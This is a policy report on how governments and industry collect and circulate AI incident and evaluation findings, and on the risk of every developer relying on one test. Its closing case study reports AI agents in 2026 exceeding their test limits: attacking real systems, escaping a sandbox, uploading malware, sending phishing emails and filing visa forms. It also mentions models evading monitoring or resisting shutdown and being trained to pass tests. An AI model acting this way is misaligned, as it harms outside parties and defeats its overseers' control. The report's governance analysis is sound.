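# Government circulation of AI incident and evaluation findings, and the risk of relying on one safety method

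## What is being proposed, and what is the worry?

In AI governance, circulation means that a public body gathers reports of AI failures and the results of safety tests, works out the lessons, and sends them to every developer. Aviation, medicine and cybersecurity have had such schemes for years, but they are new to AI. On 16 October 2026 three US agencies published voluntary practices that ask developers to share failures and near misses with the government, according to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*. ("SI", for super intelligence, is the administration's term for AI.) The White House's Super Intelligence Force, a working group, has also told companies that reporting is a national security duty, though with no stated means of enforcement, as UA.News' *US requires AI companies to report incidents* noted. Circulation is meant to help firms learn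 from each other's mistakes, but the worry is that they will all come to rely on whichever test the government favours and miss whatever that test misses.

### TWA Flight 514

The crash that led the United States to set up its aviation reporting system illustrates the purpose of circulating safety findings. On 1 December 1974, Trans World Airlines Flight 514, a Boeing 727 approaching Dulles airport near Washington, flew into Mount Weather in Virginia, about 25 nautical miles from the airport, killing all 92 people aboard.

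The National Transportation Safety Board, the federal accident investigator, reconstructed the descent in *Aircraft Accident Report Trans World Airlines, 727-231, Berryville, Virginia* (1975). A controller cleared the crew for the approach when they were 44 nautical miles out, but gave no altitude. The captain took this as permission to descend immediately to 1,800 feet, the figure on the side-view drawing of his approach chart. "Eighteen hundred is the bottom," he told the first officer, according to the FAA's *Boeing 727-231*. The overhead drawing on the same chart showed a minimum of 3,400 feet for that stretch. The captain noticed the higher figure on the way down but decided that it did not apply to him. The controller assumed that the crew were responsible for staying clear of the ground.

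About six weeks earlier, another crew had made the same descent on the same approach. They landed safely and realised how low they had descended, and how early, only when they reviewed the chart afterwards. The NTSB did not name their airline, but NASA Aviation Safety Reporting System's *From There to Here, With Your Support* (1996) identifies it as United. That January the airline had started a programme that let pilots report safety problems anonymously and without punishment, and the crew used it. United investigated, asked several of its pilots to read the chart (they all read it correctly), and spoke to the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) at the Dulles tower. United's representative understood from the conversation that controllers would in future give this clearance at about 30 nautical miles. United then notified its own crews but made no recommendation to the FAA.

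Other airlines heard nothing, according to *Cross-Industry Applications of a Confidential Reporting Model*, a National Academies chapter on the reporting system. United's warning got no further than the FAA, which had no routine for passing it on. Linda Connell, a former director of the reporting system, told AOPA, the American association of aircraft owners and pilots, that the FAA "said it didn't know what to do with the information".

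Nobody can know whether a bulletin would have saved Flight 514. TWA and the US Air Force had both told the FAA that pilots might misread the words "cleared for the approach". The FAA had cautioned its controllers about this kind of misunderstanding in December 1970, then cancelled the notice the following June. But TWA's pilots had not heard that the wording had already led another crew to descend to 1,800 feet over the same hills. The NTSB regretted that nobody had investigated the earlier descent in a way that might have led to "broad and timely dissemination" of United's message.

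### The terms, with examples from AI

An incident, broadly defined, is an event in which an AI system caused harm or acted outside the limits set by its developer or user. In July 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, began reviewing transcripts of its cybersecurity tests and by the next day had identified three cases in which Claude had gained access to outside organisations' systems. SC Media's *AI testing contracts need a retrospective right* reports that the review covered more than 141,000 test runs and that two of the organisations Anthropic managed to reach had not noticed anything.

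Legal definitions are mostly narrower. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) compares several of them. The OECD and the EU's AI Act count only harm that has happened. California's law SB 53 also covers some events short of harm, such as a model deceiving its developer to get round monitoring in a way that materially raises the risk of catastrophe.

A near miss is an event that could have caused harm but did not, such as the October 1974 descent. In a plausible AI example, an Anthropic test model submitted 20 visa applications through a public form on the State Department's website, 19 of them in August 2026. UA.News reported that the department processed none of the applications. A model that oversteps its limits without doing damage fits the definitions of both an incident and a near miss, and Sidhu and colleagues list the boundary between the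 two among the field's unsolved problems.

An evaluation is a planned test of what an AI system can do, tends to do, or can be made to do. *The Agent Incident Registry* (2026), a proposal for a database of agent failures, describes an evaluation called AgentDojo, which gives an AI agent (a model that can use software tools) 97 ordinary tasks and 629 security cases. AgentDojo then checks both what the agent wrote and the state in which it left its surroundings.

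Circulating findings is different from collecting them. The Frontier Model Forum, an association of large AI developers, made this distinction in its slides for a May 2026 workshop, which the US standards agency NIST published as *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026). The slides describe incident reporting as one-way, from a company to an authority, so that the authority knows what is happening, and information sharing as going in several directions, so that everyone learns. There is already an example of such sharing in AI that involved no public body. Anthropic reviewed its old tests because OpenAI had announced a breach by OpenAI's own agents, according to the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic's Claude AI hacks three companies without authorization*.

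An official method is a test or procedure that a public body requires or treats as sufficient proof of safety. The October practices do not qualify, because they are voluntary and nobody certifies firms for following them. TechTarget reports that NIST and its industry partners are trying to develop standardised ways of testing AI models. One of these would become an official method if a regulator required it or accepted a pass as sufficient proof of safety.

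In a monoculture, most developers depend on the same test, tool or supplier and so share its weaknesses. Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta were all customers of Irregular, a company that runs cybersecurity evaluations. Constantin (2026), in *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart*, reported that models from all four broke into real systems during Irregular's tests in 2026, and that Irregular attributed all the breaches to one issue. No government had told the four to use the same supplier. Monoculture can therefore develop in a market without official encouragement, which matters when judging how much an official method would be to blame for it.

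### Four things a public body can do

Arguments about "incident reporting" often conflate four activities. A public body can collect reports, circulate the lessons from them, set a common format so that every firm describes a failure in the same terms, or prescribe a test that every firm must run.

Any of these can exist without the others. In 1974, the FAA had United's information and did not circulate it. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026), a governance index, therefore separately scores whether a reporting channel exists, whether the law requires reporting, whether near misses are covered and how information is passed on. Developers also have a reason to want these activities kept separate. In its slides, the Frontier Model Forum cautions against sharing schemes that accidentally trigger reporting obligations, presumably because a firm may not send an informal warning if it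 fears the warning will count as a formal notification.

The case for a common format is fairly easy to make. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, looked at reporting in healthcare, transport and cybersecurity and found that voluntary reporting in healthcare had missed incidents and produced data that nobody could compare. It proposed a standard classification for AI incidents, with room for the needs of different sectors. Sidhu and colleagues add that conflicting definitions cause trouble because a definition determines who must report what, but that several classification schemes can coexist in one database, since one may sort incidents by cause and another by the harm done.

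The worry about monoculture is mainly about the prescribed test. A form on which every firm reports what went wrong leaves each firm free to look for problems in its own way. A compulsory test also leaves firms this freedom to some extent, provided that they and regulators keep treating it as a minimum. If they start to accept a pass as enough, nobody has a reason to pay for further testing.

Still, the other three activities can also lead to reliance on one safety method. With a common format, firms will build their monitoring to catch what the form covers. Sidhu and colleagues observe that the definition of an incident affects what gets monitored and investigated. The October practices define a "control incident" as significant uninstructed action by an AI agent that compromises the operator's controls, and an action does not count as uninstructed if an attacker directed it. A developer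 that built its monitoring around that definition alone could be poor at detecting agents that attackers had hijacked. A format can also become outdated. Sidhu and colleagues point out that under a classification by technology drawn up before transformers, the design behind today's language models, most incidents would now fall under "other".

Circulated lessons can drift too, and faster, because they may arrive ready to install. In August 2026, a group of more than 120 technology organisations around the chipmaker NVIDIA proposed a Shared AI Findings Exchange, or SAFE, for confidential reports of AI security incidents and near misses. Infosecurity Magazine's *NVIDIA Group Proposes SAFE Initiative for Agentic Threat Intel Sharing* quotes its backers as saying that SAFE could also publish reusable tests, detection rules and reference configurations. These would help, especially at small firms,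 but they would also be the cheapest option for any firm to run and the easiest to defend after an accident. A public body's version would carry even more weight. Most of an industry could end up using such a test and little else, even if no one made it compulsory. SAFE is a draft from industry, though, and for AI this drift is so far a prediction.

### The argument on each side

A developer sees its own failures and few of anyone else's. Yet companies deploy agents built on similar models and connect them to similar systems, so a fault found at one firm often exists at others. SC Media's *Defend AI together, or fail alone* therefore argues that no company can learn every failure mode from its own agents. Companies have little reason to share their failures, because the firm that publishes one faces embarrassment and perhaps a lawsuit, while its competitors learn from it without either. Near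 misses are the most likely to go unreported, since an agent that probes a boundary and fails leaves no victim to complain. Suppliers can be as reticent as developers. *Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more* (Martin, 2026) reports that in August the company declined to tell a reporter whether the same flaw had affected any other clients. OpenAI did promise in September to disclose incidents even when nobody was harmed, and published six. At least two dated from May, according to The Standard's *OpenAI reveals six new cases of AI misbehavior, vows transparency*, so its competitors had waited about four months to learn of them. A public body can ask every company for reports, has no product to protect, and can combine reports that look trivial individually. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) makes much the same case, adding that such a system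 narrows the gap between what industry knows and what government knows.

People who argue against a single method accept nearly all of this, but they worry about what happens once the lessons become one test. Every test leaves something out. If developers test in different ways, a danger that one developer misses may be caught by another, and the government can then warn the rest. If they all run the same test, they all miss the same dangers and there is no warning to circulate. An official test also gives developers a target. They can train a model until it passes, either deliberately or by keeping whichever version scores best, and the score then improves while the danger stays the same. A public body's approval makes this worse, because customers, insurers and boards stop asking whether the model is safe.

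There is still a reasonable case for a common test. Results from different tests are very hard to compare. AgentHarm, another evaluation that *The Agent Incident Registry* describes, tests whether an agent refuses harmful multi-step tasks, and a good result on it says little about how the same agent would do on AgentDojo's security cases. With one test, a regulator can rank models and track them over time. A common test also costs less because each firm doesn't have to build its own, which small firms may be unable to do. And it stops developers from shopping around for a lenient tester, which is tempting when they choose and pay the evaluator. But if either AgentHarm or AgentDojo became the official test, regulators would miss what the other one measures.

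### What would count as evidence

The number of reports is a poor measure of how well a reporting system is working. A rise may mean that more is going wrong, that people are more willing to admit mistakes, or that the definition of an incident has widened. NASA's newsletter marking twenty years of the aviation reporting system cited more than 338,000 reports and 2,500 alerts and said the system had saved lives, but did not estimate how many.

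Fewer repeated failures would be much better evidence. Circulation is meant to prevent events like the second descent at Dulles, when the same mistake happened for the same reason at an airline that someone could have warned. To find such repeats in AI, people need a database that records how each failure happened as well as who was harmed. *The Agent Incident Registry* proposes such a database for agents, with required entries for the system's architecture, the mechanism of the failure and the control involved. It compares existing databases and finds that the OECD's incident monitor and the MIT tracker do not make the agent's mechanism explicit.

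Even then, it is unclear how to count failures. Irregular called the breaches at Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta "the exact same evaluation-environment issue", which would make them one failure, but Anthropic alone counted three incidents. Sidhu and colleagues leave open whether a recurring failure should count once or many times, and the answer could determine whether a scheme appears to succeed. It is even harder to tell whether a scheme caused an improvement. After Flight 514, the FAA redesigned procedures, changed its radar software and ordered airlines to fit ground-proximity warning equipment, which its own account ranks as the most significant of these changes. A later fall in crashes into hillsides would therefore not by itself show that reporting worked. Clearer evidence would be a firm that received a warning, checked its own systems and found the fault before it did any damage. Evidence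 for the monoculture worry would be dangers that another method caught after several firms had passed the official test.

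## What do governments now collect about AI, and what do they pass on?

By early December 2026, a company building advanced AI could end up reporting a single failure to a White House task force, two federal agencies, California's emergency office and the European Commission. Hardly any of these bodies had to tell other developers what they learned. The main schemes, one of them still a draft, work like this:

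| Scheme | Who reports, and to whom | What, and how fast | What must come back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Super Intelligence Force demand (US, October 2026) | AI companies, to the White House task force | Rogue behaviour by their models; no set deadline | Nothing |
| Incident practices from NIST, NSA and CISA (US, October 2026, voluntary) | Organisations that train or test advanced agents, to CAISSI and the NSA | Control incidents and near misses; no set deadline | Nothing |
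| Pre-release review (US, August 2026, voluntary) | Developers, to federal agencies | Access to new models up to 30 days before release | Nothing |
| SB 53 (California) | Developers of frontier models, to the Office of Emergency Services | Critical safety incidents; 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | A yearly anonymised summary, from 2027 |
| Code of practice for general-purpose AI (EU) | Companies that signed it, to the EU's AI Office | Serious incidents; 2 to 15 days | Nothing |
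| Article 73 of the AI Act (EU, from December 2027) | Providers of high-risk systems, to national authorities | Serious incidents; 15 days, sooner for the gravest | Nothing |
| Frontier Model Forum (industry) | Member companies, to one another | Flaws, threats and dangerous capabilities; continuous | Members learn from each other |
| Shared AI Findings Exchange, or SAFE (industry, draft) | Organisations that join, to the exchange | Security incidents and near misses; "timely" | Guidance, and perhaps ready-made tests |

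### Reports to the White House and federal agencies

The Super Intelligence Force made its demand in October, after Anthropic told the State Department about the visa applications that its test model had submitted. The task force's leaders warned AI companies that they would not tolerate "delayed notification, inadequate corrective action, and a failure to take responsibility" (Stan, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, 2026). *Trump AI directive sparks questions* (Gold, 2026) called this a rare attempt by the administration to exert more power over the industry. But the task force named no penalty and has not yet set up a system to receive the reports. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, is to build one that gives the government early warning of breaches, hacks and jailbreaks (prompts that get round a model's safeguards).

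The task force has 120 days to send the president its recommendations, which puts the deadline in the first half of February 2027. It discussed no new laws or rules at its first formal meeting, on 15 October. Two days later its head, Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, cited the visa applications as an example of why the task force was considering mandatory reporting, according to MeriTalk, a news site that covers government technology.

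It is unclear whether other developers would hear about what firms report. Clayton wants a process that lets companies and agencies spot harms and coordinate their response, which could include warning the rest of the industry, but his account of the visa case mentions no such warning. The government told Anthropic to help the affected organisations, patch their systems and prevent a recurrence. Other companies testing agents that can fill in public web forms had to learn of the case from the news.

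Clayton also told his interviewer that he wants "candid and comprehensive" dialogue with companies. He may struggle to get it, because the task force has announced no protection for firms that report, and one of its leaders is Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, according to CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"*. The commission can sue companies for unfair or deceptive conduct, so a company's lawyers would hesitate to send the task force a frank account of a near miss that nobody outside the company knew about. *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a September policy brief from the AI governance research organisation GovAI, recommends trying out safe harbours, which give firms some legal protection in return for reporting early and candidly.

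The voluntary practices that NIST, the NSA and CISA (the federal cybersecurity agency) published in October are more precise about what to report. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* explains that a computer system is the target of an ordinary cybersecurity incident, whereas an AI system is the source of a control incident. An agent can therefore cause a control incident without hacking anything, for example by making an unauthorised payment or contacting outsiders. The practices also cover near misses that carried a "reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk" of a control incident. The agencies ask organisations to send information about incidents and near misses to CAISSI and to the NSA's Super Intelligence Security Center, and to tell the public what they can as early as feasible. Neither National Law Review nor The Vanguard USA describes any commitment by the agencies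 to send lessons back to those organisations.

Still, the practices pass on some of what the government has learned. According to ExecutiveGov, a trade publication, NIST based them partly on CAISI's experience running secure tests of advanced models, and a group drawn from NIST's AI consortium commented on them. One piece of advice is to design controls on the assumption that agents will often find and exploit misconfigurations. A small developer that had never seen this happen would benefit from knowing it. But this advice is more general than the specific warning that TWA's pilots needed in 1974.

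NIST plans to set up a community of organisations that would exchange lessons about AI incidents, and to study what AI-specific reporting and information sharing require, according to MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*. Joining the community would presumably be voluntary. ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps* reported that NIST's May workshop, which had more than 400 participants, discussed common reporting formats and coordinated ways of sharing information. NIST is also considering adding a part to its standard incident-response guide for AI systems that cause harm without anyone attacking them.

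### The undisclosed testing framework

The government also learns about AI from its own tests, and it has been more secretive about these. In early June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order asking developers to submit their most advanced models for federal review up to 30 days before release. According to Lau, Frame and Lennett's *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026), the order directed the Treasury, the NSA and CISA to develop a classified process for benchmarking those models. The White House finished the framework by the beginning of August but kept it confidential. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reports that neither the administration nor the companies have to release the results of a review or say who took part. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that the company had submitted its Astra model and that the process was "productive",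 but other developers have no right to know what OpenAI learned.

Officials briefed a handful of companies in August and told them the framework would stay private, in effect choosing which developers would know what the government was looking for. Semafor's *White House’s AI framework close-hold fuels industry concerns* reported a worry that firms outside that meeting might not volunteer for review because they knew too little about it.

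Protect Democracy, a nonprofit, requested the documents under the Freedom of Information Act and then sued. In September it narrowed its request to the text of the framework, the names of the "trusted partners" under it, the legal authority for it, and the terms on which AI companies join a clearinghouse called GOLD EAGLE. On 30 October the government replied that it had found 30 records, totaling 60 pages, and would release none of them, according to Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026), which draws on the government's letter and index. The government withheld the framework, a seven-page Word document, under exemptions for classified material, material that another law protects, and privileged internal communications. The refusal came despite an agreement the two sides had reached in September, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses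 to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

GOLD EAGLE may be the federal scheme that comes closest to circulating findings. It appears to be the AI cybersecurity clearinghouse that the June order told agencies to set up with the AI industry and operators of critical infrastructure. A clearinghouse normally collects information and distributes it to members, but the government has withheld the terms that would determine whether this one does so and whether a small developer can join.

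Governments have good reasons to keep parts of a test secret. Developers who know the questions can train for them, and a test for dangerous cyber skills could help attackers. The White House has argued that national security tests may contain classified information, according to TechRadar's *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework*. But Protect Democracy's narrowed request didn't ask for test questions. The government could publish a list of the dangers it tests for and keep the questions secret. Developers would then know which dangers to look for on their own, and outside researchers could point out any that were missing.

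It is also unclear how voluntary the reviews are. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, told Semafor that the administration was concocting a "de facto licensing regime". This is plausible given the events of June, when the government used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw two models from public access, then lifted the controls, and asked OpenAI to limit the release of another model. Developers may now treat the federal review as something they have to pass. The classified benchmark would then be an official method in practice, and few people could check it for gaps.

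### CAISSI stops publishing its results

Before the June order, the government centre CAISSI, then called CAISI, tested models before release and published assessments of what they could do. About a week after the order was signed, officials including Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, told the centre to halt the public assessments while agencies put the order into effect. The Wall Street Journal reported this in a story that Hindustan Times ran as *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*. The centre kept testing models and working with other agencies. Analysts quoted in the story doubted that it would keep sharing findings with outside researchers if security agencies gained more control.

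The halt continued long after the framework was complete. In November, Associated Press' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* reported that the centre had still not resumed, that it lacked a permanent leader, and that its officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Two former officials described that arrangement on condition of anonymity. Critics told the AP that findings might now be altered or muted to suit the industry. Others thought that being closer to the president could give the centre more prominence and perhaps increase its small budget of $10 million a year. The centre helped write the October practices, but it has stopped publishing findings from which developers could learn what went wrong with other developers' models.

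CAISI published findings until officials told it to stop. The UK AISI, whose budget is about eight times as large, still publishes some of its findings, though no law requires it to. In August it reported that models from OpenAI and Anthropic had engaged in "sustained, potentially harmful activity" against real people and organisations, as Infosecurity Magazine noted. Any developer could read this at the same time as its competitors, without joining any group. GovAI lists government evaluators, independent researchers and the companies involved among the sources that informed the public about this year's incidents.

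### Rules in Europe and China

The European Union asks for the most detailed reports. Companies that signed its code of practice for general-purpose AI must report a serious incident within 2 to 15 days, depending on severity, then send updates every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolving it. The reports must cover the chain of events, the model's role, the harm, the corrective action and the root cause, according to Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025). Signatories must also check news reports, research papers and incident databases for problems with their models, and give users and outside developers a way to report them.

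Other developers would want to read a root-cause analysis, but GovAI points out that the EU rules require neither an independent investigation nor routine sharing of lessons across the industry. OpenAI notified EU authorities after its agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in July. Other developers could learn about the case only because OpenAI, Hugging Face and outside investigators chose to publish what they knew. Other companies can't count on the Commission to brief them about a future case, though it might decide to.

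The AI Act's own reporting duty, Article 73, applies instead to providers of high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants or assess credit. This summer the EU postponed its high-risk rules until 2 December 2027 for most such systems and 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. Until then, most of Europe's experience with AI incident reports will have to come from the code of practice.

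China has required some reports for longer. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting & Government Notifications* (2025), an earlier edition of the same survey, lists two sets of rules from 2023. Generative AI providers that find illegal content or misuse must promptly stop it, correct the problem and inform the authorities, and deepfake services must report harmful content to the Cyberspace Administration of China. These duties mostly concern what people do with a model, so they would not easily apply to an agent that oversteps its limits without being instructed to.

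### Exchanges run by industry

Industry schemes put more emphasis on sending lessons back. According to the workshop slides that NIST published, members of the Frontier Model Forum tell one another about exploitable flaws such as jailbreaks and poisoned training data, threats such as attempts to gain access to their models, and capabilities that could cause large-scale harm. The Forum takes no part in mandatory incident reporting, and in its slides it warns against deadlines too short for a thorough analysis.

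Only the Forum's members benefit directly, and they are large companies that already see many failures of their own. The Forum's categories suit dangers that arise when somebody attacks a model or misuses its capabilities, but they do not clearly cover this year's breaches, in which agents went beyond their limits with no attacker involved. A company would have to decide whether such a breach was an exploitable flaw, a capability of concern or neither.

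SAFE, the draft exchange from the NVIDIA-led alliance, would cover such cases better. Members would notify anyone affected in good time. Reviewers would examine the model and everything around it, including its tools, monitoring, suppliers and the people operating it. The exchange would then publish guidance that others could apply and check, and no single vendor could control its findings. The Linux Foundation, which supports the proposal, says the exchange is meant for learning rather than blame.

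SAFE can't offer legal protection, though. The draft leaves members' existing legal, contractual and regulatory obligations in place, and a private exchange can't stop a court from demanding a report. Firms may therefore share the incidents that embarrass them least. The six companies that signed the White House accord in September have made a looser promise to "meet regularly to establish standards and best practices". They could use those meetings to learn from each other quickly, but six of the most important companies in AI could also settle on one set of practices without outsiders being able to object.

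### Bills in Congress

Two bills would create boards like those that investigate aviation accidents. Senator Edward Markey's bill would set up an independent board of five members with the power to subpoena evidence. The board would have to publish its findings and recommendations after each investigation, and it would run a voluntary, anonymised system for reporting near misses, according to ExecutiveGov's *Cybersecurity Bill Seeks Independent Cyber Incident Probe*. The ROOT CAUSE Act was introduced in the House on 18 November with a sponsor from each party. Its board would sit within CISA, identify the causes of major cyber incidents and recommend ways to prevent them. The board could not regulate anyone, and its reviews would assign no civil or criminal liability, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *US Lawmakers Propose CISA Board to Review Major Cyber Incidents*. The protection from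 liability ought to make witnesses more willing to talk. A majority of the board would have to vote for each investigation, according to ExecutiveGov's *House Republicans Introduce Bills to Address AI Cyberthreats*.

Both boards would look mainly at cyber incidents, and many AI failures are not cyber incidents. For example, when Anthropic's model applied for visas, it did not compromise any State Department system, so it is not clear that either board would have a reason to investigate.

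Representative Nathaniel Moran's AI Incident Reporting Act covers more of what can go wrong with AI itself. Developers would have seven days to tell the Commerce Department about a model that tried to evade oversight or resist shutdown, stolen model weights (the files containing a trained model), or a newly discovered ability to attack critical infrastructure. In the most serious cases, the department would have 48 hours to notify congressional leaders. It could also share reports with intelligence agencies and the police, according to Gladewater Mirror's *Moran introduces AI Incident Reporting Act to keep tabs on artificial intelligence*. Other developers don't appear among the recipients, so a company whose model has the same fault might not learn of it until months after Congress does.

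None of these bills has become law, and any that don't pass before the current Congress ends in early January will lapse. Democrats then take control of both houses, which should help Markey. In November, House members from both parties also formed an AI safety caucus, which plans to use its contacts in industry and government to work out what caused an incident and inform Congress's response (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*).

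### Who has to send lessons back?

Of the eight schemes in the table, only California's legally requires the receiving body to report what it has learned. From 2027, SB 53 requires the Office of Emergency Services to send the legislature and the governor an annual report that anonymises and aggregates the incidents it has reviewed. Developers can read the report once it is public. The office must leave out anything that would compromise trade secrets, cybersecurity or public safety. SB 53 also exempts individual incident reports from public-records requests, which gives companies some reason to be frank.

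A yearly summary like California's is a slow way to warn people. Flight 514 crashed about six weeks after the first low descent near Dulles, so a yearly summary would probably have come too late. Aggregation is also a problem, because a developer can learn from a count of incidents by type that others have had trouble with, say, agents escaping their test environments, but not which setting to check. Anonymised descriptions of how each failure happened would be far more useful to an engineer, and the office could add them as long as it protected trade secrets and security.

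Some of the most important cases may never reach the summary. According to GovAI, California officials said that the Hugging Face breach fell below the state's threshold for mandatory reporting. GovAI wants reporting laws to cover near misses and incidents during training, testing and internal use, and wants governments to ensure that lessons reach the whole industry. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, gives developers 72 hours to report, according to *Toward a Federal Framework* from CSIS, a Washington think tank. Illinois also has a frontier safety law, SB 315. A short deadline gets a report to the state sooner but does not by itself ensure that others are warned.

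The FRONTIER Act, a House bill introduced in July, could end even California's duty. It would make incident reporting a national requirement and replace the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026). By late November, Representative Lori Trahan, who co-wrote the bill, was revising it to expand incident reporting and override only state laws that are less strict, Lau and colleagues reported. Her Republican co-author had not agreed to the changes. If Congress passed the original version without adding a duty to circulate lessons, American developers would report incidents to the federal government and lose the only summary a state had promised them.

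## Would shared reports have prevented the AI agent breaches of 2026?

Shared reports would not have prevented most of the breaches. AI agents broke into or misused real systems from January 2026 onwards, but the developers did not know about any of the cases below until 20 July at the earliest, so they could not have shared them sooner. Most of the breaches had already happened by then. Sharing did expose one fault that had gone unnoticed for about six months, and a faster warning might have prevented one later incident.

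| Case | When it happened | When the developer knew | When others heard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, test breach by an early Claude Opus 4.6 | January | August | Public, September |
| Anthropic, three other test breaches | From April | 24 July | Victims, from 27 July; public, 30 July |
| Google, three test breaches | May | Late July | Public, 18 September |
| Meta, test breach | Before late July | Late July | Public, early August |
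| OpenAI, breach in an outside company's test | Before late July | 29 July | Public, 4 August |
| OpenAI, Australian Medicare statistics portal | 18 June | August | Australian government, 10 September |
| OpenAI, New South Wales government website | June | 29 September | State government, by 2 October |
| OpenAI, attack on Hugging Face | 11–13 July | 20 July | Public, 21 July |
| OpenAI and Anthropic models in a UK AISI test | 25–28 July | OpenAI, 3 August | Public, 4 August |
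| Anthropic, false police tip | 18 July | 28 September | Police, 7 October |
| Anthropic, 20 visa forms | One in May, 19 in August | Late September | State Department, 8 October |

### Four developers, one tester

All four developers in the table had breaches in tests run by Irregular. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) explains how the company's breaches happened. Irregular gave the model a capture-the-flag exercise, in which it had to break into a simulated machine and retrieve hidden information. The model was told it had no internet access, but it did. When its search led to real systems, it attacked those too. Anthropic attributed this to a misunderstanding with Irregular.

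The other developers' accounts match. OpenAI (2026) said on 4 August that Irregular had told it on 29 July of a breach in the same type of exercise, with the same unintended connection. The National CIO Review's *Meta AI Model Hacks External System During Security Test* reports that Meta's Muse Spark model also got online through a configuration error in an Irregular test. Irregular blames the same issue for Google's breaches and says it told the developers concerned in late July, according to The Business Times' *Google joins OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta in disclosing AI hacks*.

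Irregular's post-mortem, *Addressing Recent Incidents*, traces the problem to a single test scenario. Irregular's engineers had invented a company name that matched a real website, and models from several developers attacked that website. Anthropic reports that its three breaches arose in three different scenarios. In one of them, the model uploaded malicious software to a public library of Python code, and 15 real systems downloaded and ran it. The open internet connection can explain that case, unlike the matching name. The same is true of the January breach, which Anthropic reported in September. It also happened in a test built by Irregular, with internet access left on by mistake.

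This is a correlated failure, in which several firms fail together because of a shared cause. A mistake by one supplier, Irregular, exposed all four developers, whereas it would have taken four separate mistakes if each had built its own tests. None of Irregular's customers noticed until late July. However, relying on one supplier made the repair quicker. Irregular knew which developers to warn, told OpenAI two days after hearing from Anthropic, and says it had fixed the fault before Anthropic's public disclosure on 30 July.

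The models did not all behave alike once they were online. Google says its model stopped in all three cases. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company and kept going.

The remaining cases had other causes. The Irish Times' *Google says its Gemini AI model hacked three other companies* (2026) counts the Hugging Face attack among those involving Irregular, but OpenAI stated that the Irregular case was separate. In the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI's models escaped from an isolated test environment by exploiting a previously unknown software flaw, whereas in Irregular's tests the way out was already open. UK AISI ran its own test and had deliberately turned on internet access. The visa forms and the police tip came from Anthropic's own tests on live websites. Press accounts of the Medicare breach describe an OpenAI agent but mention no outside tester.

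### Which breaches could a warning have reached?

The January breach resembles the first low descent near Dulles in 1974. Every later breach in Irregular's tests depended on the same kind of open connection. If somebody had spotted that connection in January and told Irregular's customers, the customers could have checked their own tests before April. But nobody noticed the January breach at the time, whereas the first crew in 1974 realised their mistake and reported it. Even in July, when Anthropic was looking for this kind of failure, it missed the breach because it overlooked a set of transcripts (the records of what a model did in each run) in its search.

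No developer's report could have prevented the breaches of May and June either, or the Hugging Face attack. The false police tip came later, on 18 July, two days after Hugging Face disclosed the attack. But OpenAI traced the attack to its own agents only on 20 July, according to its technical report. Until then, other developers had no reason to think the news concerned their own tests.

UK AISI is the only organisation that a faster warning might have helped. It began its test on 25 July, four days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack and one day after Anthropic found its three breaches. It wanted the agents to be able to download tools, as a human attacker would. It told them which networks they could attack and named several systems they could not, but it did not explain how they could use the open internet. UK AISI considers this omission a possible cause of what followed. It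 recorded 19 events in which models went beyond the test, two of them involving OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The Record reported that Anthropic's Mythos 5 created fake online personas and sent phishing emails to real software developers.

On 30 July Anthropic published a lesson that applied directly to this test. It said Claude would probably have stayed off the internet if the instructions had clearly explained which systems were in and out of scope. If UK AISI had received that advice on 24 July, it might have rewritten its instructions or postponed the test. But it would have been hard for any reporting scheme to deliver the advice that early, because Anthropic had found the breaches only that day and may not yet have worked out the lesson. A warning on 27 July, when Anthropic told Irregular, would have saved a day at most, because UK AISI's own monitoring detected unusual data transfers on 28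 July and its staff contained the activity within about an hour.

The 19 visa forms in August came later still, and by then Anthropic had its own breaches to learn from. It had already turned off live internet access for cybersecurity tests and some other high-risk ones, but extended this to all its internal tests only in October, according to HuffPost Greece's *AI agent της Anthropic υπέβαλε 20 αιτήσεις για βίζα στις ΗΠΑ*. Anthropic seems to have treated July's breaches mainly as a lesson about hacking tests, when a model filling in web forms could also overstep its limits. A report from another company about agents on government websites might have corrected this. OpenAI identified the Medicare breach in August too, but without the exact days it is impossible to tell whether a prompt warning would have reached Anthropic in time. (PJ Media's *AI Filed 20 Visa Applications. Trump’s White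 House Wants Answers* (2026) dates the 19 forms to August 2025, when no such warning was available, but HuffPost Greece and UA.News both put them in 2026.)

Earlier notice could only have limited the damage in Australia, because OpenAI's agents had entered the Medicare portal and the New South Wales website in June, before OpenAI knew about either breach. But if OpenAI had told the federal government in August, agencies could have started searching their logs and closing weak points weeks sooner.

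Google's public silence from late July to September probably did not cause another breach, because Irregular had already repaired the fault and Anthropic had described it. But it delayed the news that a fourth developer was affected, which outsiders needed to judge how much the industry depended on one tester.

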